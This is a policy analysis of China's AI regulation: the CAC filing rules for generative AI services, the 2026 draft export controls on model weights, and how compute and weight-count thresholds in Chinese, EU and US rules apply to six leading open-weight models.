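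The document was not legally binding, but companies tended to follow such texts because regulators relied on them. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, called the clause a big deal and said that enforcing it would hurt the many Chinese start-ups using Llama 2. It also suggested that Beijing's motive was to avoid depending on American models as it had on American chips.

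Three months later, the requirement was missing from the draft national standard. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, read the omission as a clear change of policy after objections from industry and experts, and concluded that companies could now fine-tune models such as Llama 3 and offer them to the public. The final standard also omits the clause, so the text now in force does not bar unfiled base models.

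A company that uses an unfiled model must still put its own service through the full procedure, because the lighter registration is only for applications that call a filed model. Article 7 of the Measures also requires providers to use foundation models from "lawful sources", but does not define the term. An official who distrusted a foreign model could cite that article or keep asking for more tests.

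The deleted clause would have barred Chinese companies from building public services on unapproved models, giving open-weight developers a strong reason to seek approval. Now each host can seek approval for its own service, even if the model's original developer is abroad and has never dealt with the CAC.

### One model, four companies

Suppose a lab in Shenzhen publishes an open-weight model called Birch and offers no chatbot or API. A firm in Chengdu hosts the unchanged weights for the Chinese public. A firm in Wuhan fine-tunes Birch to give legal advice, and a firm in Singapore runs it for customers outside China.

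| Company | Must it file in China? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen lab, publishes weights only | Generally no | It opens its own public chatbot or API |
| Chengdu firm, hosts Birch unchanged | Yes | It limits the system to its own staff |
| Wuhan firm, offers its fine-tuned version to the public | Yes | It keeps the version in-house or only publishes the new weights |
| Singapore firm, serves customers abroad | No | It offers the service to people in mainland China |

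The Chengdu firm has a weak case for the lighter registration because the lab has no filed service for the firm to call. If the lab later filed its own Birch chatbot, the firm's case would be stronger, because the CAC's notice covers applications that call a filed model through an API "or other means". The CAC's local office could still object that the filing covered the lab's service, including filters and monitoring that the firm did not copy with the weights.

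The Wuhan firm must complete the full filing procedure even if the lab has already filed. Fine-tuning can change how a model answers the test questions, so the lab's results would no longer apply to the new version.

The Measures would also apply to the Singapore firm if it opened its service to people in China. The CAC could not easily fine a company with no Chinese office, but Article 20 lets it ask other agencies to take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it.

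Unlike the Shenzhen lab, many large open developers also run public services. DeepSeek offers a chatbot and an API as well as weights, so it has to file for the services. If such a lab tunes a model to pass the CAC's tests and then publishes the same weights, users in Brazil or France get a model with the same refusals. They can fine-tune it to answer, but the filing requirement has still affected a product that the Measures do not cover.

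### Labelling, cybersecurity and newer drafts

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, according to XJTLU, a university in Suzhou. A mandatory standard requires both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The Chengdu firm would have to add both to images that Birch produced. A person running a private copy could produce images with neither. However, online platforms must also check what people post, so a label might still appear once the image was posted.

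The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a general article on AI. The article provides for state support for research and computing infrastructure, and for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. It creates no separate filing duty for people who publish weights.

Other new rules also regulate services. Interim measures on AI that imitates human companionship came into force in July 2026, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The newsletter also reports that the first stage of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. This shows that the CAC enforces its rules against applications on a large scale, but the campaign covered many kinds of violation, so the figure does not show how many of the products lacked a filing.

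The CAC is also revising its general rules for internet services. 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the second public draft, released in July, has a new section on AI services. The section covers labelling, the use of algorithms to manipulate public debate and the response to major AI safety risks. The provision on safety risks could apply to more than content, but the summary doesn't specify what a provider would have to do.

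### Proposals for a general AI law

Chinese legal scholars have tried to fill the gap by drafting AI laws. A model law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, revised in 2024, would require permits for AI uses listed as risky. It would also allow legal liability to be reduced or removed for people who release AI free of charge under open-source terms, if they prove that they have a compliance system meeting national standards and have taken safety measures. A rival draft led by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law appeared the same year, and neither draft is an official bill.

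The academy's proposal would have protected publishers of weights from liability, which is a separate risk from filing. The Shenzhen lab has no service to file, but someone harmed by a modified copy of Birch might still sue it. The condition for this protection is sensible because it rewards work that a lab can do before release. However, it would also favour established companies over volunteers, who may have no compliance system to show a court.

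The government has not adopted either draft. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that the country still had no unified AI statute, a day after the state planning agency promised to speed up work on one. At the agency's press conference, the official Wang Ruomeng spoke of safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. A law written on that basis could cover training or the release of weights, which the Interim Measures do not cover.

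Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, may act sooner. Its draft regulation on the AI industry, which was open for comment until 27 August 2026, has a separate chapter on open source. 高 describes plans for open-source communities and licences, protection from liability for open-source data, and graded safety assessments for open-source AI. If developers had to complete these assessments before publishing a model, they would be a much more direct check on open weights than filing. But the regulation is mainly meant to promote the industry, and a city cannot override national law.

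### Whether filing slows frontier development

Experts have disagreed about how strict the system is. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, as writing that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, described the system as closer to licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan on public chatbots. Zhang's description better fits the older algorithm registration and the lighter route that 955 applications have now taken.

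Even a strict licence would do little to slow frontier development if it didn't test for frontier abilities. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the CAC's tests to focus on content. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, translated the 2024 draft of the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). It concluded that the draft dealt with some cybersecurity concerns but was mainly meant to prevent output that the Communist Party found objectionable.

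None of the 31 risks in the final national standard specifically concerns a model's ability to hack computers or help build weapons, although broad items such as endangering national security could cover some answers that help with either. Under the February 2024 document, providers were supposed to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but the final standard has no such instruction. A highly capable model could therefore do well on the standard's tests if it answered political questions correctly, and even a weak model would fail if it answered them badly.

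Filing may still hold back Chinese developers, at least a little. Geopolitechs wrote in early 2024 that the requirements might constrain the industry, though it expected clear standards to help in the long run. Staff work on keyword lists and repeated fine-tuning when they could be making the model more capable. A delayed launch also postpones revenue, and two months matter in a field where a model can fall behind within half a year. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might respond by selling to businesses or launching abroad first.

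The filing rules mostly burden labs when they offer a finished model to Chinese consumers. The rules set no limit on training compute, and a lab can use an unfiled model internally to help build the next one. They also haven't prevented large open releases. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts fifteen organisations in China, four in the United States and eight elsewhere that have published an original model with at least 250 billion weights on Hugging Face since the start of 2025. The count cannot show how many models China would have produced without the filing rules, and it leaves out closed American models of that size. But if the rules seriously obstructed large models, fifteen Chinese organisations would probably not have published them.

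Bit Wise also raised the possibility that China could later use the filing process to address frontier risks. Officials already get access to public services before launch and can hold them back, so they could add tests for hacking or weapons knowledge to the standard. This would work well for a closed Chinese chatbot. But if the Shenzhen lab's next model failed such a test, the CAC could keep it off Chinese hosting services while the lab still posted the weights for users elsewhere. To stop that, Beijing would need a rule on publishing weights or sending them abroad.

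## China's draft export controls on model weights

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on the technology behind its largest AI models. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, including published weights. But the Commerce Ministry appears to count the first upload of a restricted model as an export, which would need a licence that officials grant automatically. As of early December 2026 the controls still appear to be a draft, although a temporary duty to register exports has been in force since 16 October.

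### From private talks to a draft

Chinese officials began private talks in June about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the Commerce Ministry led the talks, and the companies involved included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The only written plan at that stage came from a roundtable of legal scholars and had no official standing. Under its tiered system, developers of basic models would only have had to file them, while the most capable future models would have stayed in China. For an open-weight model, the top tier would have meant a ban on release, because nobody can keep a downloadable file inside one country.

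According to Trivium China, a research firm, Beijing was trying to balance three aims: keeping Chinese models competitive, limiting security risks and keeping control. Open release helps Chinese models compete by winning users abroad, but it gives up control of the weights.

A dispute over a company sale also influenced the draft, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine South Wind Window. Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, which would have put technology developed in China under American ownership. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus said it was independent again.

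Officials consulted leading companies before publishing the draft. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites two lawyers who took part. The lawyers said officials kept adjusting the technical criteria for AI as the industry advanced, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

### What Announcement No. 48 does

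China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The proposed entries have no legal force until the ministries adopt them. The public could comment until 15 November. An earlier revision of the catalogue, on battery technology, took about six months from draft to final text in 2025. If this revision takes as long, it will come into force around April 2027.

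The registration duty is separate and already binding. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register on a ministry website before they export any of the listed technologies. The announcement names four situations:

- A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
- It licenses technology from inside China for use abroad.
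- The technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign party.
- The ministry requires registration in some other case, by a notice or similar means.

The second could cover an open-source licence, and the third would cover a sale like that of Manus. The duty also applies to exports that were under way on 16 October.

A company that registers must identify itself, the recipient and the technology, and give the destination, intended use and expected price. The ministry said in published answers to reporters that exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement requires them to register but doesn't require them to wait for approval.

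### Prohibited and restricted technologies

Companies cannot export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The draft lists 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies across the three industries. The table gives the AI entries that matter most for models, as 荣 and the ministry describe them.

| Area | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" to provide services | Models trained on "important data" to provide services |
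| Size and ability | None reported | Core technology of models that meet any one of three tests |
| Agents | High-performing agents made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other high-performing agents |
| Cybersecurity | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |

Core data is the most sensitive class under China's Data Security Law and includes data that bears on national security or the lifelines of the economy. Important data is the class below it. These entries apply to models of any size, so a developer that trained a small model on confidential records of the national power grid might be unable to export it, even if it was weaker than hundreds of downloadable models.

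The cybersecurity entries could matter more for general models. A model that is good at writing software can often find flaws in it too, and some models can write programs that exploit those flaws. The developer of such a model could not get an export licence if officials treated it as "malicious code generation" technology, but could apply for one if they treated it as a tool for finding vulnerabilities. The more natural reading is that the entries cover only tools and methods made for these purposes, because otherwise they would cover most strong coding models.

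The restrictions on agents could also overlap with those on models. 荣 reports that one test covers planning technology that can split a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and a 90% success rate on the steps. Another covers technology that can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy. A developer might meet such a test through the model or the software around it. A developer that published only the weights could argue that it had exported a model and not an agent.

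### The three tests for large models

荣 reports that the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- Its abilities are among the best in the world, meaning a place in the top ten.

玉渊谭天 gives the same three figures. The first matches the threshold in the American state laws and the 2025 US diffusion rule. The second has no equivalent in the EU and US thresholds. It covers Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, regardless of how much compute Moonshot used.

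Officials can count a model's weights if they have the file, but for compute they would depend largely on the developer's figures, as EU officials do. A model's rank is harder to settle because it depends on the test used and on what other companies release. The same model can come ninth for coding and thirtieth for medical questions, and neither account names the ranking that officials would use.

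Suppose the Shenzhen lab behind Birch, the fictional open-weight model, finishes a successor with 1.5 trillion weights, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. The new model is below the first two thresholds but ranks eighth in the world in March, so its core technology is restricted. In May, American companies release three stronger models. Birch's successor, though unchanged, falls to eleventh place, and the lab no longer needs a licence to export it.

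A model restricted only by the ranking test could therefore face a delay of just a few months. Models above the other two thresholds would stay restricted until the ministries amended the catalogue. The Commerce Ministry has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but has set no timetable.

The ranking test also covers leading models that laws based on compute alone would miss. California's law would not apply to a leading model built by distillation with far fewer than 10^26 operations, but the Chinese draft would restrict it as soon as it reached the top ten.

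### Whether uploading weights is an export

Under the announcement, the controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Anyone could therefore keep downloading, copying and sharing Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4. The exclusion leaves unclear how the controls would treat a finished model that its developer has not yet published.

The ministry's answers to reporters fill most of this gap. They list the open-sourcing of AI technology among the technology exports that would qualify for "automatic licensing and other convenience measures". A developer would not need even an automatic licence if uploading weights were not an export. So the ministry apparently treats the first publication of a restricted model as an export, and the model as free of controls from then on.

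Officials issue an automatic licence to anyone who applies properly, without weighing the merits. The ministry expects developers to be able to release their technology almost as soon as they declare it. Under the draft, the Shenzhen lab would apply for a licence and post the weights of its new model once it received one. A bank in Milan could then download the weights without applying for anything.

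荣 interprets the draft more generously and concludes that it would not really restrict fully open-source models such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, since they have entered the public domain. The two interpretations have the same result for models that are already public, but not for models not yet released. On the generous interpretation, a lab could post the weights first and rely on the public-domain exclusion afterwards. But then the ministry would have had no reason to offer automatic licences for open-sourcing.

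Developers' behaviour supports the stricter interpretation. According to 玉渊谭天, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered with the ministry under the temporary registration duty and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. The duty does not mention uploads by name, but the companies, or the officials advising them, seem to have thought it covered these releases.

The registration form suits a private sale better than a public upload. A lab that posts weights publicly cannot identify the recipients and has no sale price to report. It could perhaps name the hosting site as the recipient, but a Chinese lab that uploaded only to ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, would be naming a company in China, even though people abroad could download the weights. The ministry's answers put open-sourcing on the list without distinguishing between hosting sites, so the choice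 of site probably doesn't matter.

Neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers define open source, so it is uncertain whether a model like Kimi K3, whose licence fails the EU's test, would count. The Chinese exclusion depends on whether technology has become public, so it may cover any model that can be downloaded freely. 玉渊谭天 quotes the lawyer 刘红梅 as saying that companies could not export prohibited technology at all, so an automatic licence would presumably not be available for a model trained on core data. If someone published such a model anyway, its developer might argue that it was now in the public domain, but officials would be very unlikely to accept this, because it would let a company escape the prohibition by violating it.

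The draft restricts a model's core technology, which could include training methods and code that the developer keeps secret even after publishing the weights. If the Shenzhen lab posted its weights and then sent its private training recipe to a partner in Seoul, it might still need an ordinary licence for the recipe.

### Why API access is left out

The ministry mainly asks whether restricted technology moves out of China. A customer in Brazil who uses a Chinese model through an API receives answers but not the weights, so the draft does not apply. It also does not apply to apps, websites or online software built on a restricted model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise reports that the controls cover overseas deployment but not API access.

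Under the Chinese draft, a company in Hangzhou could offer foreign customers a model like Fable 5 without a licence. The June order against Anthropic left in dispute whether American companies can do the same with their models.

There is also a commercial reason for leaving APIs alone. Chinese developers earn money abroad by selling API access, and needing a licence for each customer would hurt them in competition with American companies. Without controls on APIs, foreign rivals could use a Chinese model's answers to train their own models, which is called distillation. That risk probably worries Beijing less while Chinese developers have more to learn from American models than the other way round.

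The ministry does not apply its principle entirely consistently. Its answers exclude lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, even though those users receive some weights. The exception makes sense if a version small enough for a phone has lost much of the original model's ability.

The ministry counts putting the full model on a foreign customer's computers as an export of restricted technology, so the developer would need a licence. If the developer instead ran the model in its own cloud abroad, where it could keep control of the weights, it could qualify for an automatic licence.

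### Compared with the US diffusion rule

The rescinded US diffusion rule also controlled private transfers of weights and left API access alone. The two governments part ways on first publication.

| Way of reaching foreign users | China's draft | US diffusion rule of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Outside the controls | No new restriction |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Export; automatic licence possible | No licence for companies from the United States or 18 partners in most countries, under security conditions |
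| Private copy for a foreign company | Licence required | Licence required, with a presumption of denial for companies from unlisted countries |
| First publication of weights | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence | Outside the controls, with no notice |
| Copies of published weights | Outside the controls | Outside the controls |

In the United States, a developer could have published its weights without notifying the government. The Chinese procedure would give officials notice and, if they ever stopped issuing licences automatically, let them refuse one. To get the same powers, American officials would first have had to change the general exclusion for published material, and might then have had to defend the change under the First Amendment. A court challenge is a much smaller risk for China's ministry.

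Both governments justified treating open models favourably by citing the models' benefits. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) notes this justification for the American rule. The Chinese ministry wants to support an open-source "innovation ecosystem".

A company's location could matter under the Chinese rules, as it did heavily under the American rule. The ministry says its draft is not aimed at any country, and 玉渊谭天 says that Washington divides the world into friends and rivals while Beijing controls types of transaction. But the ministry also promises extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making.

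The ranking test partly resembles the floating threshold in the American rule, under which a strong open release could free weaker closed models from control. In the Chinese draft, any strong release, open or closed, could push another model out of the top ten, but this would free that model from control only if it was also below the other two thresholds.

The draft would also give some developers a reason to publish their weights. 荣 points out that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 cannot use the public-domain exclusion because it is closed. If a foreign bank wanted to run such a model on its own machines, the developer could apply for an ordinary licence, which officials might refuse, or publish the weights under an automatic licence. The incentive would mainly apply to companies that earn their money from installation and support, as under the American rule.

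### What developers did next

Chinese developers continued to publish models after the announcement. Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3 for download by 22 October, completing the model's staged release, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It is unclear whether Z.ai registered the release with the ministry.

The case of DeepSeek and MiniMax is more informative, because both companies registered and then went ahead within a week of the announcement. The procedure therefore delayed them little. However, 玉渊谭天 published this news while trying to calm fears that China was closing its AI industry to foreigners. Two successful applications are also little evidence of how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous, and both companies registered under the temporary system, which is lighter than the licensing system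 that would replace it.

Comments closed on 15 November, and the announcement sets no date for the final catalogue. Until that catalogue takes effect, the registration duty will continue, and the ministries can still change the three tests or the treatment of open-source releases.

### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

Outside observers have expected China to crack down on open models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026), written two months before the announcement, notes that the releases continued anyway. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can now choose cheaper Chinese models to host and adapt themselves. In July, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

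Webster also co-wrote *Beyond DeepSeek*, in which Meinhardt and colleagues find that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not the only cause. They trace the background to two shocks in late 2022. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Chinese developers had to catch up despite having less access to the best hardware.

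Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that China cannot match American spending on hardware, so it publishes models and lets developers around the world improve them. Open release partly offsets the chip controls. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt a popular open-weight model to run well on their own products, which can make customers less dependent on Nvidia's software.

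These advantages depend on China's position, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that government support may not continue. A country that is behind gains users and outside help by publishing its models, but if Chinese developers took the lead, they would be giving their best work to American competitors. They would also need less help from abroad if the United States relaxed its chip controls or China made enough good chips of its own.

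Security concerns could change the policy sooner. Webster notes that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights for cyberattacks, including on Chinese networks. The ministry cites the danger to critical infrastructure as one reason for the draft. If an open-weight model contributed to a serious attack on a Chinese power company, officials would struggle to defend an automatic licence for the model's successor.

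American policy also influences Beijing's decision. Trivium China reports that the release of Kimi K3 increased anxiety in Washington, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. Sanctions might persuade Beijing that open release no longer wins enough foreign users to justify the risk. They might instead make it more determined to publish, since it is hard to stop the rest of the world from using freely available weights.

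If the ministries wanted to hold back a model, the draft would let them do so without a new law, by amending the catalogue. For example, they could require an ordinary licence before the release of models with strong hacking abilities. This requirement would apply even to a lab that only posts weights, which the domestic filing rules do not cover. Gradient Flow already advises businesses that rely on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider, because future versions may not be released everywhere at once or with downloadable weights.

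## Which open-weight models the thresholds catch

None of six leading open-weight models is known to have used 10^26 training operations, the threshold at which the American state laws begin to apply. The EU's threshold of 10^25 falls in the middle of the group, so a small difference in training compute can determine a developer's duties. China's draft would restrict the largest models based on their number of weights, but not those already public.

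### Size, compute and revenue of six models

Developers usually publish how many weights a model has but not how much compute they used to train it, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates compute from the number of weights and training tokens, or from the chips and the length of the training run. If it has neither, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this last method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of nearly five for one model.

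Where no figure is available for a model, the table gives one for an earlier model from the same developer.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Training compute | Licence | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | Probably 1 to 3 × 10^25 | Moonshot's own, with a revenue clause | Probably not |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | At least 9.4 × 10^24 | MIT | Unclear |
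| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 754 billion for GLM-5.1 | 4.4 × 10^24 for GLM-4.7 | MIT for GLM-5.2 | Unclear |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba, China | 2.4 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max | Weights promised in July | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2 | Open-weight | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | About 120 billion | 4.9 × 10^24 | Apache 2.0, an open-source licence | Yes |

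The compute figures for GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Max and gpt-oss-120b come from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), by Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI. They rate their estimate for gpt-oss-120b "confident", the one for GLM-4.7 "likely" and the one for Qwen3-Max "speculative". The figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro use the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token. The Decoder gives the size of GLM-5.1. NDTV reported the size of Qwen3.8 Max when Alibaba announced a preview and said it planned to release the weights.

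OpenAI's model, from August 2025, is the oldest of the six, but it is still popular and its compute is the best documented.

TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) puts Moonshot's annual recurring revenue at $300 million in July. That figure projects current sales over a full year, whereas the state laws count actual revenue from the previous year. Moonshot could pass $500 million in a later year if its sales keep growing. Alibaba and OpenAI are far above that amount.

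### Kimi K3 worked through

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it picks 16 of its 896 experts at a time and has 104 billion active weights. Training therefore took about

6 × 1.04 × 10^11 = 6.24 × 10^11 operations per token.

At this rate, Kimi K3 would reach 10^25 operations after 16 trillion training tokens and 10^26 after 160 trillion. The model card doesn't give the number of training tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, gives 15.5 trillion tokens for 32 billion active weights. Kimi K3 would have used 9.7 × 10^24 operations with the same number of tokens, or 3.1 × 10^25 with the same number of tokens per active weight (about 50 trillion tokens in total). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning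 add to either figure, so the total is probably above 10^25. It is very unlikely to be above 10^26, because that would take about five times as much text as DeepSeek reports for V4-Pro.

Kimi K3's training compute is probably above the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, which would make the model subject to the Act's systemic-risk duties. If the compute were slightly lower, Moonshot would avoid those duties, but the model's licence would still disqualify it from the open-source exemption. Moonshot could contest the systemic-risk classification by arguing that Kimi K3 is weaker than the most advanced models. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But it also describes the model's performance as frontier-level and better than that of the other models tested, which would make the argument difficult to win.

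Moonshot's earlier licence came closer to meeting the EU's test. Willison quotes the clause Moonshot added to the MIT licence for Kimi K2, which required large commercial users to display the model's name. The European Commission allows licences to require attribution, so that clause might have been acceptable. Moonshot lost an exemption by adopting a stricter licence for Kimi K3, but it probably couldn't have used the exemption anyway because K3 is so much larger than K2.

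Kimi K3 is below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The US diffusion rule would have exempted it both because its weights are public and because its training compute is under 10^26 operations.

Kimi K3 exceeds the Chinese draft's threshold of 2 trillion weights, but it is exempt because Moonshot had already published it.

### The six models against each rule

In this table, "exempt" in the EU Act column means exempt only from the documentation duties. The other marks in that column show whether a developer has those duties and whether it also has the additional ones for systemic risk.

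| Model | EU AI Act, in force | State laws, California's in force and the others starting in 2027 | US diffusion rule, rescinded | Chinese export controls, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Covered | Below threshold | Exempt | Exempt |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Unclear | Below threshold | Exempt | Exempt |
| GLM-5.3 | Unclear | Probably below threshold | Exempt | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Probably covered | Unclear | Exempt once published | Covered until published |
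| Mistral Large 4 | Unclear | Unclear | Exempt | Does not apply |
| gpt-oss-120b | Exempt | Below threshold | Exempt | Does not apply |

DeepSeek V4-Pro shows how much can depend on a small amount of compute. DeepSeek says it trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.2 × 10^13 = 9.4 × 10^24 operations.

That is 6% below the EU threshold, and training on two trillion more tokens would have reached it. DeepSeek then trained specialist versions for different subjects and combined them into one model, which may have taken the total above 10^25. If so, DeepSeek must assess and reduce systemic risks. Otherwise, because the model has an MIT licence, the company needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

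OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. It was trained with about half the threshold amount of compute and has an open-source licence, so it qualifies for the exemption.

To reach the state threshold, Z.ai would have had to train GLM-5.3 with about 23 times as much compute as GLM-4.7, which seems unlikely within a year. Reaching the EU threshold would have taken only 2.3 times as much, which is quite possible. Mistral Large 4 is harder to place. Its 2024 predecessor was already above the EU threshold, but a mixture-of-experts model can take less compute to train than an older model even if it has many more weights.

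The state laws may cover more open-weight models as developers train larger ones. Epoch AI separately projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, starting with xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Moonshot probably used two to five times as much compute for Kimi K3 as for Kimi K2.5, released six months earlier. Another increase of that size might or might not take its next model past 10^26.

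### How a model can be strong with little training compute

Edwards and Emberson rate models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2. xAI's closed Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.4. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so the models are about equally capable by this measure. But Grok 4's estimated training compute is 5.0 × 10^26 operations, 86 times the estimated 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5.

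The compute thresholds therefore put two similar models in different legal classes. Grok 4 is above the EU and state thresholds, while Kimi K2.5 is below both. The ratio of their training compute is uncertain because Edwards and Emberson call the Grok 4 estimate speculative. But even if Grok 4 took only 10^26 operations, that would still be 17 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 took. An index score is weak evidence of any one dangerous ability, so the comparison doesn't prove that the two models pose the same risk.

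Part of the difference probably comes from better algorithms. Moonshot says that changes to its architecture, data and training methods made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. If so, a run of 10^25 operations now achieves what would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 with the older methods. A second improvement of the same size would raise that to 6.25 × 10^25, although a regulator would still count 10^25. The 2.5 is the company's own figure, but other evidence also suggests that algorithms are improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier models within a year.

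A fixed threshold also keeps covering models that are no longer impressive. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold, but its original version from March 2023 scores only 126 on the index. Lowering the threshold to cover Kimi K2.5 would also bring in many more old models.

Distillation also lets a developer gain abilities without doing all the training itself. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of using millions of exchanges with American models as training data. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 on five million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, or 50 billion tokens, would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, which is 0.3% of the EU threshold. Even the stricter US diffusion rule would probably have missed this, because training on the exchanges would account for far less than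 10% of the model's total training operations.

How much distillation contributed to Kimi K3 is uncertain. Moonshot also trained nine specialised models of its own and distilled them into the final one, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, describes efficiency as how developers with little compute can compete. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

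A model can also perform better when it uses more compute to answer a request. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps at length before answering, and users can often choose how much of this they do. Kimi K3 has low, high and maximum settings, and Moonshot used the maximum for its published results. A threshold on training compute doesn't account for these differences, because the model's training compute is the same at every setting. The developer of a closed model can limit how long it works on a request, but people who run open weights can let the model work for as long as they can pay for the chips.

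In its technical report, Moonshot classes both reinforcement learning and answering users as compute spent after deployment, but California's law counts reinforcement learning as training. A regulator that relied on a developer's own categories could therefore undercount a model's training compute.

### Whether other tests would be fairer

A law could classify models by tests of what they can do, regardless of how much compute their developers used. This would treat Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 much more alike. It would also work for small models. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 23 billion active weights and would need about 72 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, but it beats GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model, on one test of using software tools. Government testers can already examine open models. The American CAISI and the British AISI have both measured how well GLM-5.2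 can carry out cyberattacks.

The strongest objection is that developers need to know their duties before they finish a model, and they cannot always predict its abilities. According to EconoTimes, Z.ai said GLM-5.3's hacking abilities grew faster than expected during the last stage of training. The choice of test also matters. The same K2-Horizon model lags well behind closed models in expert scientific reasoning, so one test might include it and another leave it out. For open weights, a test would also have to account for improvements users make later.

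The European Commission can already designate smaller models based on their capabilities. But in February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had lowered the priority of the planned rules on designation criteria. Without clearer criteria, developers just below the threshold have little basis for predicting whether the Commission will designate their models.

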